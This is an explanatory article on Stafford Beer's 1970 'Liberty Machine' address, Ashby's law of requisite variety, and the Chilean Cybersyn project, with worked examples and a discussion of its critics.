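# Stafford Beer's "The Liberty Machine": a 1970 address on cybernetics and democratic government

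## The 1970 address and the ideas behind it

"The Liberty Machine" is an address on cybernetics and government that the British cybernetician Stafford Beer (1926–2002) gave in Washington, D.C., in October 1970. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and organisations. Beer, who came to it from factory management, preferred to call it the science of effective organisation. His "liberty machine" was a government built as a network of offices that act on shared, current information instead of waiting for orders from above. He hoped such a government could move quickly without becoming a tyranny. A little over a year later he was in Chile, trying out related ideas on nationalised industry for Salvador Allende's government. He used the phrase again in his 1973 lecture series "Designing Freedom".

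### The occasion

Beer was speaking to the American Society for Cybernetics. Umpleby's *ASC History* traces the society to a discussion group that met monthly in Washington in the late 1950s. Its founders incorporated it in 1964, and the first directors included people from the CIA, the Atomic Energy Commission and IBM, which makes a talk on redesigning government a less surprising choice for this audience. Grogan (1994), in *Stafford Beer Bibliography to January 1994*, lists the talk as the keynote to the society's Conference on the Environment, held on 8 and 9 October, and gives its subtitle as "Can Cybernetics Help Rescue the Environment?" *Futures* printed it in December 1971, and Spartan Books reprinted it in 1972 as a chapter of *Cybernetics, Artificial Intelligence and Ecology*.

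Published accounts don't help much with the question in the subtitle. The historian Eden Medina summarises the address in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011), her book on Beer's work in Chile, and rhatto reproduces the passage in *Adds Cybernetics Revolutionaries book summary*. It covers government offices, information and bureaucracy, but not pollution or ecology. The closest thing to an answer is in Li's *Reader's Guide to Platform for Change*, a guide to Beer's 1975 book. Li lists pollution and overpopulation alongside nuclear weapons as threats, and describes institutions that cope less and less well as the world grows more complex. Beer may therefore have seen the environment as one more problem that governments were too slow and clumsy to handle, so that the rescue would have to begin with the governments, but this is inferred from a related text. Neither Medina's summary nor Li's guide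 records what Beer told the conference about the environment.

Beer was forty-four and had just left his last salaried job. Andrew Pickering (2010), in *The Cybernetic Brain*, outlines his career. After a year of philosophy and psychology at University College London and army service in India, Beer joined the Sheffield steel company Samuel Fox in 1949. He set up an operational research group there, probably the first in Britain outside the armed forces. (Operational research applies mathematical models to practical operations; in the war its practitioners had worked out, for example, the best pattern for aircraft to fly when hunting submarines.) From 1956 he ran a similar group for the parent company, United Steel, with more than seventy scientific staff in a building he named Cybor House. In 1961 he founded SIGMA, Britain's first operational research consultancy, and in 1966 he became development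 director of the International Publishing Corporation, then the world's largest publishing company. He left in 1970 after a boardroom disagreement and worked independently afterward. He still had professional standing. Munger (2023), in *The Tragedy of Stafford Beer*, notes that the Operational Research Society elected him president in 1970, and Grogan records that he addressed a committee of the US House of Representatives the same year.

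### Systems that nobody can fully describe

The ideas behind the address go back to Beer's first book, *Cybernetics and Management* (1959). In a classification that Pickering reproduces, Beer called some systems simple, such as a window catch, billiards and penny tossing, and others complex, such as a digital computer, the planets and the profitability of an industry. Physics or statistics can deal with all of these because they are, in principle, knowable and predictable. Beer put only the economy, the brain and the company in a third class, "exceedingly complex" systems, which Medina quotes him as calling "so involved that they are indescribable in detail". The company was his favourite case. He wrote that it is not alive but has to behave very much like a living organism, adapting to its surroundings and learning from experience.

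A government that tries to steer an economy is dealing with at least one exceedingly complex system, although government itself is not on the 1959 list. Beer later maintained that a single model could describe the body, the firm and the state.

Beer relied partly on the black box, an idea from electrical engineering, to explain how anyone could regulate a thing that nobody can describe. An engineer can learn how a sealed box behaves without opening it, by feeding in different electrical signals and watching what comes out. Beer held that a manager can treat parts of an organisation in the same way. In a passage that Medina quotes, he wrote that it is "not necessary to enter the black box" to understand what it does. On this view, a minister does not need a complete description of a steelworks, but does need to know how its output responds when coal runs short or prices rise. However, the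 engineer learns only about the signals tried so far, and the box may do something new when a new one arrives. The regulator must therefore also be able to respond to behaviour that nobody has yet seen, and for this Beer relied on a theorem.

### The law of requisite variety

In cybernetics, variety is the number of different states a system can be in. It grows fast as parts are added. Ten on-off switches have 1,024 possible settings, and twenty have more than a million. The British psychiatrist Ross Ashby, whose work Beer built on more than anyone else's, proved a limit on what a regulator can do against a given amount of variety, and called this limit the law of requisite variety.

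Suppose a regulator faces nine possible disturbances and has three possible responses. A table with a row for each disturbance and a column for each response can show the outcome of every combination. Ashby assumes that the same response to two different disturbances gives two different outcomes, so no outcome appears twice in a column. The regulator must pick one cell in every row. With nine rows and three columns, it must use some column at least three times, so it cannot keep the number of different outcomes below three. The study notes *Ashby Ch 11* give the general form, which is that with *r* disturbances and *c* responses, the number of outcomes is at least *r*/*c*.

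If only one outcome is acceptable, it can appear at most once in each column, so three responses can handle at most three of the nine disturbances. The other six lead to an unacceptable outcome whatever the regulator does.

Logarithms turn the division into a subtraction, which is how cyberneticians usually write the law:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(regulator)

Measured in bits, the nine disturbances have a variety of about 3.2 and the three responses about 1.6, which leaves about 1.6, or three outcomes again. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Principia Cybernetica, subtracts a further term for buffering, the passive absorption of shocks. A full granary is a buffer because a poor harvest then requires no response. Ashby's slogan "Only variety can destroy variety" means that, buffers aside, the only way to reduce the number of outcomes is to give the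 regulator more responses.

Ashby's textbook, *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), adds a second limit, which matters at least as much for government. The amount of regulation cannot exceed the amount of information that the regulator's channel can carry. A regulator with a thousand responses does no better than one with three if the incoming reports distinguish only three situations. The book also ties regulation to survival. A mouse escaping from a cat may turn its head, change its posture or lose an ear and still count as having survived, and good regulation keeps it within the states that count as survival.

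In *The Status of Requisite Variety*, Dewhurst (1991) argues that the law is a limited tautology, useful in some control problems, and that people who treat it as an empirical truth may miss good options. The table partly supports this. The result follows from counting wherever the assumption about the columns holds. But that assumption is a factual one, and it often fails in government, where one response can cover many disturbances. For example, an unemployment payment helps a dismissed worker whether the employer closed because of a flood, a strike or a bad investment. The law therefore constrains government much more on problems that need different treatment in different places than on those that a general rule can settle.

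### Why command fails

If the regulator is a cabinet directing a society by orders, it needs as many different orders as there are kinds of trouble that call for different treatment, and reports good enough to tell them apart. Medina applies this to politics, stating that nobody can truly control another person without an answer to every attempt at subversion. Munger focuses on the limits of communication, arguing that the information a society needs cannot all pass through one human brain, and that a strict bureaucracy lets an organisation act on a larger scale but makes it slower to react or narrows its range of action.

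Beer had made the point about delay ten years earlier, in a paper on the automatic factory that he gave at a 1960 symposium on self-organisation in Illinois. He compared such a factory to a "spinal dog", an animal whose nervous system has been surgically cut off from the higher parts of its brain. The few remaining managers had to act as the missing brain, but they had only occasional and very limited contact with the rest of the body. Beer thought the animal had a poor chance of survival. His remedy at the time, as Pickering describes it, was an artificial brain that would run the factory without human intervention, while managers decided which factories should grow and which should close. A reader of that paper might understandably have been nervous later about what he planned for a country.

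A ruler who is short of variety can either restrict what the ruled can do, which is coercion, or increase the variety of the regulator, most easily by letting more people regulate. If the same nine disturbances are shared among three offices, each office faces three and has three responses suited to them. Three divided by three is one, so every office can hold its results to a single outcome without orders from the centre. This works only as long as each disturbance stays inside one office. When trouble spreads from one office to another, they have to communicate.

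Much of this resembles the Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek's case against central planning. Hancock (2024), in *Spontaneity and Control*, reports that the two men met only once, at that same Illinois symposium. But Beer did not conclude that the centre should withdraw. According to Munger, Beer thought complete decentralisation leaves an organisation unable to pursue any strategy and generally ends in self-interest.

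### Control without domination

Beer used the word "control" to mean a system's regulation of itself so that it adapts and survives. He dismissed what most people called control as "a crude process of coercion". Medina reports that critics repeatedly accused him of building computer systems for rule from above, and she attributes much of the confusion to his own definition of the word.

His model was homeostasis, the ability of a system to stay stable under outside disturbance by adjusting itself. The human body, for example, holds its temperature by sweating and shivering, without a conscious decision. Beer wanted managers to bring about something similar in organisations by linking the parts sideways, so that changes in some parts could absorb a change in another. Each part would then keep some freedom to vary its behaviour without upsetting the whole. The analogy is incomplete because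 a body has a temperature it needs to hold, whereas people disagree about what their society should hold steady. Counting a society's possible states cannot settle that disagreement.

In a 1969 speech to UNESCO, Beer said that a sensible manager becomes "the system's own designer", leaving the system's internal behaviour alone and changing its structure so that different behaviour comes naturally.

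Beer saw that homeostasis also makes institutions hard to change. *Challenges to Comprehension Implied by the Logo* quotes his address to the International Cybernetic Congress of September 1969, in which he described reformers who expect either to have some success or to be "flung off the premises". Usually neither happens, because the institution readjusts around the reformer's demands and keeps its main features. If Beer was right about this, good advice and gradual reform will both fail for that reason.

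### "This Runaway World", a week later

Beer drew that conclusion in public within days of the Washington conference, at the annual conference of the Teilhard Centre for the Future of Man in London on 16 and 17 October 1970. The Centre was devoted to the ideas of the French Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. The conference and Beer's talk were both titled "This Runaway World: Can Man Gain Control?" In the talk, which Medina quotes, Beer said that government in its present form could not handle the problems of modern society. "What is needed is structural change. Nothing else will do." He said the evolutionary approach to social change no longer worked, and over the years he had realised he was "advocating revolution". He wanted a revolution intended "to devise wholly new methods for handling our problems", not one "with bombs and fire", which might destroy what mankind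 had successfully built.

The sociologist John McHale took a calmer view in a paper he prepared for the same conference, later published in *Man Plus* (McHale 1972). He agreed with Beer that institutions were archaic and confined by nineteenth-century practice, and that unrestrained industry was damaging the physical environment. But he thought that much of the apparent chaos was a new order emerging, and that mankind was becoming able to steer itself because it was now linked across the whole planet. Beer had given up waiting for that. The quoted passages don't explain how a peaceful revolution, which somebody with power would have to want, could get past institutions that are so good at absorbing change.

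Medina writes that Beer "unknowingly foretold" his own involvement with Allende. Hindsight strengthens that impression, since calls for structural change were common in 1970, but the timing is still striking. Allende's government took office in Chile less than three weeks after the London conference. Medina (2012) recounts in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*, a magazine adaptation of her book, that one of the government's officials, the engineer Fernando Flores, wrote to Beer the following July.

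## How the liberty machine was meant to work

Beer said he used the term "liberty machine" because it was "so very easy to condemn the whole idea as totalitarian", in a passage of the address that Pickering reprints in *The Cybernetic Brain*. He was referring to the metasystem, the part of an organisation that looks after the whole and deals with questions the other parts cannot settle in their own terms. Beer wanted cybernetics to show that a metasystem is not a "supra-authority", a bigger boss above the existing ones, but he admitted that this would be very difficult.

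As Medina describes the design, information replaces authority as the basis for action, and the network of offices works close to real time, so officials can act on a report while it is still accurate. Different offices make different decisions, but none may threaten the survival of the whole organisation, in this case the government.

Damn Interesting (2012), a popular history site, describes a "hypothetical utopian government" that responds to the public's needs. This goes further than Medina's account, which places government offices in the network but does not mention citizens.

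### The argument in steps

Medina reports Beer's conclusions more fully than his reasons, so some of the steps between them have to be reconstruction.

Beer himself claimed that bureaucratic procedure gets in the way of action. He gave his clearest reason in 1973. According to the lecture notes in Solving for Pattern's *Stafford Beer* (2013), he argued that the "relaxation time" of institutions, the time they take to settle after a disturbance, no longer suits the rate at which disturbances arrive. If a ministry needs four weeks to recover from a shock and a new shock comes every two weeks, the ministry never settles. Applying this argument to the 1970 address is a reconstruction, though Beer was already complaining that year about information that failed to reach the people who needed it.

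*Stafford Beer in memoriam* (Thomas and van Zwanenberg, 2005) revisits a lunchtime talk in which Beer made one such complaint to administrators of Britain's National Health Service. Beer saw the service as three separate blocks (hospitals, general practices and local health authorities) preoccupied with their internal power struggles. He asked his listeners to imagine spectacles that showed only the movement of information in a hospital. They would see a very ill patient crawl out of bed to a public telephone and ring the hospital to ask how he was, although the hospital had that information a few yards away from him. They would also see the filters that replace real information with "as well as expected".

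The explanation of why a network should do better is also partly a reconstruction. Beer said he had collected "scores of examples" of foremen in related departments who kept each other informed over tea or by telephone. No organisation chart showed these contacts, and in Pickering's account of Beer's view, the charts were useful at most for apportioning blame. If Beer was right about the foremen, hierarchies already depend on sideways communication that they don't officially recognise, and the liberty machine would have made such communication the normal way to govern.

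Medina also attributes to Beer the claim that a network of shared information prevents tyranny from the top, but does not describe in detail how he thought it would. One plausible explanation is that a ruler who receives every report and passes on only some of them can hide failures and keep each office waiting for instructions, which is much harder when all the offices have the same figures and may act on them.

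The argument applies only to power that comes from controlling information. A president with no secrets from the offices may still command the army, set their budgets and dismiss their staff. If every office can see every record, the president's office can see them all too. Beer acknowledged a related danger in the health service talk, where he said that consolidated electronic files raised problems of confidentiality, but that these "can and will be solved". The problem remained twenty-five years later. Thomas and van Zwanenberg recount that in 1995 and 1996 the medical profession protested openly about the security of systems, not designed by Beer, that fed records of hospital care in England into a central database.

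The limit on each office appears in Medina's account. Its purpose is presumably to stop one office's remedy from causing problems for another, since offices share rivers, roads and budgets. Corfield (2023), in *Stafford Beer*, records a general rule from Beer's management cybernetics that the parts of a system should have as much autonomy as possible "short of threatening the integrity of the whole". On this reading, the limit is the small amount of central control that remains once the offices have taken on everything they can handle. *Transitional programme*, a review of Medina's book in Radical Philosophy, presents the liberty machine and the viable system model, Beer's account of what any organisation needs to survive, as ways to handle the tension between decisions from above and decisions from below.

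### One reading from a river

An invented example illustrates the design's benefits and risks. A meter downstream of a factory with 300 workers records ten times the permitted level of a solvent. Under the existing procedure, the report spends a week in each of four offices: the laboratory, the district council, the regional water board and the ministry, which alone can order the factory to stop. The ministry issues the order on day 28. If the factory releases 50 kilograms a day, 1,400 kilograms have entered the river by then. If the leak stopped in the second week, the ministry closes a factory that is no longer polluting the river.

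In the liberty machine, all four offices see the reading at once. The water board, as the competent office (the one responsible for the river), stops the discharge the same day, so at most 50 kilograms get through.

Now suppose the meter was faulty and the river was clean. The water board closes the factory just as quickly and sends 300 people home. A waterworks downstream sees the same figure and shuts its intake, and the health office tells the town not to drink from the tap. Under the slow procedure, a clerk at the district council compares the figure with one from a second meter, notices the difference and asks for a new sample, so the factory stays open.

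The delay protected the factory and the town only because somebody used an hour of it to compare two meters. The report sat in trays for the rest of the four weeks. A faster government could therefore keep the check and drop most of the waiting, but it would still have to decide what to do during the check.

Suppose a new sample takes one day. Let *p* be the probability that the alarm is true, *H* the net harm from leaving a polluting factory open for that day, and *C* the cost of closing a clean one. Waiting for the sample has an expected cost of *pH*, and closing first has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. Closing first is better when

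*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

If *C* is £60,000 and *H* is £20,000, the water board should close first only when it is more than 75 per cent sure of the reading. If *H* is £180,000, it need only be more than 25 per cent sure. Better meters would help the board estimate *p*, and a quicker laboratory would reduce both costs. But people would mostly argue about how much a day of dead fish matters compared with a day's wages, and neither improvement would resolve that.

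Beer knew that quick reactions can cause trouble. In his 1960 paper on the automatic factory, which Pickering quotes, he warned that "machines with over-sensitive feedback begin to 'hunt'", meaning that they swing back and forth instead of settling. A water board that opened and closed the factory with every reading would do the same.

### "Competent information is free to act"

Medina takes Beer to mean that the liberty machine would let officials deal with a problem quickly once they knew about it, and that expert knowledge would guide policy instead of bureaucratic politics.

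The phrase leaves out the officials. Before a factory closes, someone has to read the information, believe it and have the power to give the order. "Competent" is also ambiguous. It can mean reliable, in which case someone has to check the information. In administrative language it can also mean entitled to deal with a matter, as in "the competent office". Someone then has to grant the entitlement, which makes authority a basis for action again. The river case needs both a reliable meter and an earlier decision that the water board may stop a discharge.

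Medina objects that Beer did not critically examine what makes information competent. Beer's distinction between data and information partly answers this. As Li explains it, data is the endless supply of facts, and information is a new fact significant enough to make an organisation rethink its course. The distinction helps an office that has too many reports, but it doesn't solve the problem of the faulty meter, whose reading was new, looked significant and changed what everyone did.

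Beer's approach to models is more useful. Pickering reports that Beer wanted managers to compare each forecast with what happened and keep adjusting the model. By that standard, information is competent if acting on it keeps turning out well. The standard works fairly well for a river meter, which the laboratory can test every week, but poorly for a chemical that nobody has spilled before.

Medina also objects that Beer did not explore how cybernetics might resolve disagreements among scientists or other experts. His idea of control as self-regulation does suggest a procedure, which Pickering calls "reciprocal vetoing". Each party rejects proposals it cannot accept and the others offer new ones, until they find one that suits everyone. This could work well for a quarrel over jobs and fishing, but it is much less suited to a question of fact. If one chemist puts the safe level of the solvent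 at 1 milligram per litre and another puts it at 9, they may settle on 5 even though 2 may be enough to kill the fish.

Beer also argued in 1970 that cyberneticians were the experts on adaptation and had a responsibility to use their expertise. This doesn't solve the problem of judging experts' competence, since somebody would have to judge the cyberneticians too.

The objection about checks and balances is the most serious. Medina finds it unclear how Beer separated bureaucracy from the checks that slow a government down but prevent abuse. A defender could reply that Beer wanted a different kind of check. P2P Foundation's *Stafford Beer’s Organizational Cybernetics* quotes the cybernetician Allenna Leonard, Beer's partner in later life, who compared control in this sense to "the control of a skier going down a hill". The skier makes small corrections all the way down. In a government run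 like this, the water board would not need permission before acting, but other offices would watch it as it acted and correct it if it went wrong.

This is probably good enough for the factory, since it can reopen the next morning and the government can pay the lost wages, but it is not good enough for a demolished house or a wrongful arrest. Courts and legislatures often insist on delay before such acts because nobody can fully undo them afterward. Vetoes between offices would also be a check, but they take time too. Beer's idea of control can therefore include checks and balances if somebody works out which delays to keep. Medina complains that Beer left this unclear, and the reply doesn't resolve that complaint.

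### Who sets the limit on the offices?

Under the liberty machine's rules, no office may threaten the survival of the whole, but offices could disagree about what counts as a threat. In the river case, the finance ministry might argue that closing the factory would endanger the government because the factory pays a tenth of the region's taxes. Ministers might argue that even publishing the reading would endanger the government, since they have an obvious motive to confuse its survival with their own survival in office. It is unclear from Medina's description who would decide.

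Beer's distinction between a metasystem and a supra-authority suggests that the decision need not belong to a boss. In *Anarchist Cybernetics*, Swann gives the example of workers' cooperatives, where the same people do the work and coordinate it when the group needs a plan. The distinction works well there because everyone who has to obey the limit also helps to set it. However, the offices of a national government cannot take turns the way a few dozen people who know each other can, so a country has to elect or appoint somebody.

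Critics of the viable system model later made the same point. *Is the Viable System Model of organization inimical to the concept of human freedom?* (Thomas, 2006) collects several of their objections. Patrick Rivett asked in 1977, "Who controls the controller?" Peter Checkland, reviewing Beer's 1979 book *The Heart of Enterprise*, said that its supposedly autonomous units had only as much freedom as the cohesion of the system allowed. Werner Ulrich argued that such an organisation can keep itself stable but takes its goals from outside. These remarks were not about the 1970 address, but its offices work under much the same limit.

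Thomas thinks the critics were careless about what freedom means. He borrows three questions from the philosopher A. J. Ayer: how many obstacles people meet within the range of choices open to them, how wide that range is, and who or what sets its boundaries. An office in the liberty machine would meet few obstacles and might have a wide range of choices, but the setting of the boundaries is a problem. Thomas quotes Beer's later rule that the metasystem should intervene only as much as cohesion requires. A well-meaning metasystem could use this rule to limit itself, but the rule gives the offices no way to stop a metasystem that goes too far.

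Thomas answers that Beer's model is value-free, so anyone worried about tyranny has to judge the government that uses it. He cites the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a state is politically free if its citizens can in practice change the government without bloodshed when a majority wants to. This is a reasonable defence of Beer's science, but it gives up much of what Beer claimed for the liberty machine. If Popper's test is right, the protection against tyranny comes from elections, and the network of shared information can at best help voters if they are allowed to see it. Elections are also slow and full of procedure, as are the courts that hear disputes about them.

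## Chile, 1971 to 1973: a government tries real-time information

On 13 July 1971, Fernando Flores wrote to Beer for advice on managing Chile's main industries, which the state development corporation, CORFO, was nationalising for Allende. Flores was twenty-eight and held the third-highest post at CORFO. Beer replied that he would give up any of his consulting contracts for the chance to take part. Medina (2006), in *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation*, describes the project that followed, Cybersyn, as an early computer network for regulating nationalised industry and managing Chile's move from capitalism to socialism.

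### Did the address lead to the invitation?

The Washington address probably did not prompt Flores's letter to Beer. In *Brain of the Firm*, Beer recalls Flores saying that he had read Beer's books and had worked ten years earlier with a team from SIGMA, Beer's old consultancy. SIGMA had advised Chile's steel industry and railways in the 1960s. Medina reports that the firm took Flores on as a student, and that he went on to read *Decision and Control* and *Cybernetics and Management*. Neither Beer nor Medina mentions the address when describing the letter. *Futures* did not print it until December 1971, five months after Flores wrote, so he may never have seen it.

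But Beer brought the ideas in "The Liberty Machine" to Chile. Medina, in *Project Cybersyn*, lists the liberty machine among the sources of his first proposal to the Chileans. She writes that Beer imagined the physical machine as a series of operations rooms that received current information and used computers to "distil the information content". She calls the room his team later built in Santiago a realised version of the war room in the address. Beer traces that room to a chapter of *Brain of the Firm*, which his Chilean colleagues read in manuscript. Both accounts can be right, since he had finished the manuscript by the summer of 1971 and was probably working out the same idea in the address and the book.

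Beer reached Santiago on 4 November 1971. By the end of that year the government had taken over every major mining firm and 68 other companies, and it was struggling to run them. Medina reports that fewer than a quarter of the firms the government expropriated in the first year had been on its own list, partly because workers sometimes seized factories against Allende's wishes. The coalition parties shared out the posts of state-appointed manager, or "interventor", with little regard for competence. National economic statistics took about six months to collect. Beer thought delays like this did harm even in rich countries, because a government may still be fighting a shortage after it has turned into a glut.

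Beer and Flores's team agreed on a plan in eight days. On 12 November Beer explained it to Allende, who wanted the system to be decentralising, anti-bureaucratic and open to workers' participation. When Beer reached the top of his diagram, which he had reserved for the president, Allende leaned back and said, "At last, *el pueblo*" (the people).

### The viable system model

The diagram was the viable system model. It has five parts, which Beer based on the human nervous system:

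- System One is the units that do the work, such as the plants of a textile company.
- System Two stops those units from upsetting one another.
- System Three manages them together from day to day.
- System Four studies the outside world and plans ahead.
- System Five sets the overall direction.

Each unit in System One is also a viable system with five parts, so a plant sits inside a company, the company inside a sector, and the sector inside national industry. According to Medina, most Chilean state enterprises had no equivalent of System Four.

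Medina's account of the liberty machine leaves open who would decide when an office threatened the whole. The model gave Chile a procedure for this, under which a higher level would step in only when a lower one had failed to solve a serious problem within an agreed time.

### What the team built

Cybersyn had four parts, and the government regularly used only one of them.

| Part | Purpose | How far it got |
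|---|---|---|
| Cybernet | Telex machines linking state firms to Santiago | In regular use until the coup |
| Cyberstride | Software to pick out important changes in daily production figures | Temporary version running in March 1972, first printout from the permanent one in November |
| CHECO | A simulator for testing economic policies | Experimental models only |
| Operations room | A place for managers to see the figures and decide | Prototype ready around the new year of 1973, never in operational use |

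Telex machines, which send typed messages over a network, suited a country short of foreign currency. Medina notes that the national telecommunications company had 400 of them in storage, left over from the previous government. The team could use only one mainframe computer, and each firm sent figures once a day, so "real time" meant daily at best. Beer recalls that in May 1972 the team needed a week to adjust the software to eight series of figures, but by July the software was handling thirty figures routinely.

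The simulator's team did not want anyone to rely on its results. The national statistics it used were out of date, and some were older than others, so the model combined conditions from different months. Beer planned to feed it daily factory figures instead, but never did.

The operations room was a hexagon ten metres across with seven chairs. People in the chairs pressed large buttons to call up slides, which designers had drawn by hand. Beer wanted workers' committees to use such rooms eventually, and chose buttons so nobody would need to type. He also said the buttons removed "the girl between themselves and the machinery". Medina takes this remark as a sign that the designers expected men to hold power.

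Estimates of the system's reach differ widely. Medina, citing Allende's May 1973 message to Congress, writes that 26.7 per cent of nationalised industries, which earned half the sector's revenue, belonged to the system "to some degree" by then. Beer says it included about 60 per cent of enterprises in October 1972, and elsewhere gives about 70 per cent for the end of roughly the same period. He may have been counting firms with a telex link, since he admits that the team had not yet calibrated the software for many of the figures. The 26.7 per cent figure is the safer guide to how much of industry the system monitored.

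### From a cotton mill to the minister

An invented cotton mill shows how an alert was supposed to work. A team of operational researchers charts the mill's production and chooses about ten things to measure, including absenteeism, which Beer used as a rough sign of unrest. The team and the mill's management, which was often a workers' committee, agree on two figures for cloth. Capability is what the mill can make under present conditions, say 10,000 metres a day. Potentiality is what it could make if the obstacles were removed, say 12,500.

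On Monday the mill makes 8,000 metres and reports this by telex. The computer works out three ratios:

productivity = actual / capability = 8,000 / 10,000 = 0.80

latency = capability / potentiality = 10,000 / 12,500 = 0.80

performance = productivity × latency = 0.64

The ratios put a cotton mill and a cement works on the same scale. The software compares each ratio with its past values and estimates whether a change is a passing error, a sudden lasting shift or the start of a trend. It discards ordinary variation. If a drop in one of the mill's ratios looks important, the software warns only the mill.

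The mill then has a recovery time, say five days if a spare part takes four to arrive. If output is still low on the sixth day, the warning goes up to the textile committee at CORFO. Beer called such a warning an algedonic signal, from the Greek for pain and pleasure. If the committee also fails to fix the problem, the signal goes up again, and in principle it can reach the minister. Beer thought that would be "a disgrace", because every level below would have failed.

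The mill's freedom therefore depends on the recovery time. If it were one day, the committee would interfere whenever a part broke, while a limit of sixty days would let the mill hide a serious failure for two months. Beer wanted the researchers to set these times with the workers' help and agreement. He also wanted factories to be able to add their own measures without telling anyone what those measures stood for.

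The 1970 design relied on sharing information for protection, whereas the cotton mill is protected by a five-day delay before its superiors see the warning. A polluted river affects everyone downstream, so it makes sense to share information about it, while a broken loom can reasonably stay private. But when one factory's trouble affects another, the two principles conflict and somebody has to decide which applies.

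In practice the factories had little of this privacy. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, told Medina that his office sent each day's results to CORFO's telex room without notifying the individual interventors. Telexes cited in rhatto's extracts from Medina's book show a different routine, in which staff alerted the factory, the telex room and a CORFO director at the same time. Under either routine, CORFO would have heard before the mill's five days were up.

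### The October strike

In October 1972 truck owners stopped deliveries across Chile to protest against the government. Shopkeepers and professional associations joined them, and the US government helped pay for the strike. Flores responded by setting up a command centre in the presidential palace for about thirty-five people, including the president, the cabinet, party leaders and trade unionists. Other centres dealt with transport, industry, energy, banking, agriculture, health and the supply of goods. Telex machines connected them to the palace, and a secret telephone network of eighty-four numbers linked some of the most important people in the government, its coalition and the National Labor Federation.

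About 2,000 telexes a day passed through the network. In a passage that rhatto reproduces, Raúl Espejo, who managed Cybersyn, recalled that an interventor running out of fuel could ask the committee for his sector, which passed the request to enterprises that could help. Another might know that his raw materials were in Valparaíso and ask for a truck to fetch them. Staff also tracked which roads were open. Gustavo Silva, an energy official at CORFO, told Medina that the government used the network to coordinate 200 loyal trucks and counter the effects of a strike by 40,000 drivers.

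These exchanges are close to what Beer had hoped for in 1970. Officials learned of a shortage and dealt with it without waiting for the usual procedures, which Espejo thought would have made the task harder. Silva valued the telex partly because, unlike a telephone call, it left a written record that let people correct mistakes and see why things had happened. This record was a modest check on power and caused no delay.

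The same network also served the palace, where Flores's team compiled incoming messages into reports. Senior members of the government used the reports to make decisions, and the team sent the orders back down the same lines. Bypassing the bureaucracy in this way strengthens the people at the top. Even the fuel exchanges relied partly on authority, since the committees were dealing with state-controlled enterprises.

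Both readings are accurate, but they describe different messages. The strike is good evidence that current information can help a government act faster, but much weaker evidence that it prevents tyranny. The people using the network shared an urgent aim, the government's survival, so the strike hardly tested how offices with different aims would settle a dispute.

The strike also did not test much of Beer's design. The operations room was unfinished, and the work depended on people reading messages rather than on software that filtered production figures. Flores said of the palace network, "Forget technology", because it consisted of "normal people". Beer saw more cybernetics in it, pointing out that two of his colleagues sorted the flood of telexes into those that needed an instant decision and those that could go into a general picture. But workers also kept supplies moving by defending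 their factories, adapting machines and distributing goods themselves, and they did much of this on their own initiative.

The government survived, and one senior minister thought it would have collapsed on the night of 17 October without the cybernetic tools. Afterward CORFO used the telexes to produce a daily report on the economy, with figures only several days old. When truck owners struck again in August 1973, the government could still use the network to find trucks and open roads, but the network could not stop attacks on the trucks. Twenty people had died by the middle of the month.

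Beer and Flores drew different lessons from the October strike. Medina writes that Flores, by then a minister, came to see how little Cybersyn could do about inflation, foreign credit or a possible coup. Beer wanted to extend cybernetics to distribution and consumption, and to have workers control the system and model their own factories.

### Cyberfolk: a dial for public feeling

In March 1972, Beer wrote a paper on what he called the People Project, or Cyberfolk. Using the law of requisite variety, he argued that people needed a way to respond to the government as quickly as it could address them. Television let a government speak to everyone every day, but people could still answer mainly through parties and occasional elections. He predicted that this imbalance would build up pressure and lead to unrest.

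Beer proposed the algedonic meter, a dial that a person could turn anywhere between total disquiet and total satisfaction. In his description, a properly chosen sample of people would watch a broadcast in an official meeting place, with perhaps one meter for every three of them. An electrical circuit would add up the settings and show the total in the television studio, where both politicians and viewers could see it. Medina instead describes meters in a representative sample of homes.

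Nobody had to explain a setting or answer a question. Beer saw this as the main advantage over opinion polls, in which whoever writes the questions decides what people can object to. But the government learns very little from the signal. If the needle drops during a speech on food prices, viewers may dislike the policy, the minister or the interruption to a football match. Ashby's limit on channels applies because officials cannot respond to differences that the signal does not carry.

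Beer also knew that people might lie to pollsters because they feared identification and punishment. He did not treat this as a serious problem for his meters, presumably because the circuit reported only a total. But a total hides individuals only if nobody can see the separate dials or tap the separate wires. In a meeting place, an official could watch who turned the knob. In homes, the risk would depend on whether the equipment recorded where each signal came from. Beer's plan for factories protected people less, because each section would have its own meter on the wall, and a manager walking past could see which small group was unhappy. He mentioned rigged ballots and undue pressure, but said new technology did not necessarily make these dangers worse.

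Beer's son Simon built a set of ten meters, and about fifteen people from the project tried them out on a lecturer. They soon learned to conspire, swinging between approval and disapproval to confuse him. The team prepared a factory experiment but never ran it. Cyberfolk nevertheless gave the public a direct role, which is missing from published accounts of the 1970 design. The role was narrow because citizens could report discomfort but could not make the government respond.

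### Who would control whom?

On 7 January 1973 the *Observer* in London ran the headline "Chile Run by Computer". The Chilean magazine *Qué Pasa* claimed that the governing coalition "controls us by computer", and *New Scientist* published criticism that the system was too centralised. The *Observer*'s headline was wrong, because the operations room was a prototype and the software covered only part of industry and could not control factories. Beer was dismayed when the repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa invited him to build similar systems.

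Some of the better criticism came from inside the project. In early 1973 Espejo, Flores and their colleague Herman Schwember read a draft of a lecture in which Beer defended "effective freedom", or freedom within limits that keep the whole system stable. In an exchange that rhatto copied from Medina's book, Espejo objected that Beer had treated the revolution as a problem of control and left out power. He warned of "the danger that cybernetics might be used for social repression". Beer answered that he could not write his next book in one lecture. Medina thinks outside critics misunderstood Beer's aims but were right that the safeguards were weak, because they depended largely on how people agreed to use the system. The simultaneous alerts support her view, since they took away a factory's recovery time without anyone having to rewrite the software.

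The charge of technocracy, or rule by experts, has even more support. Engineers were supposed to work with the workers' committees, but Medina found that they often talked down to workers or dealt only with managers, and most workers never heard of the system. Tomás Kohn, who modelled textile factories, wrote to Beer in April 1973, "I haven't seen a single manager really motivated by the central concept". He thought managers accepted the work as a way to make traditional management more effective. One exception was the appliance maker MADEMSA, where an interventor reported that employees used the figures to calculate bonuses and promote collective production. But the factory dropped the project when he left.

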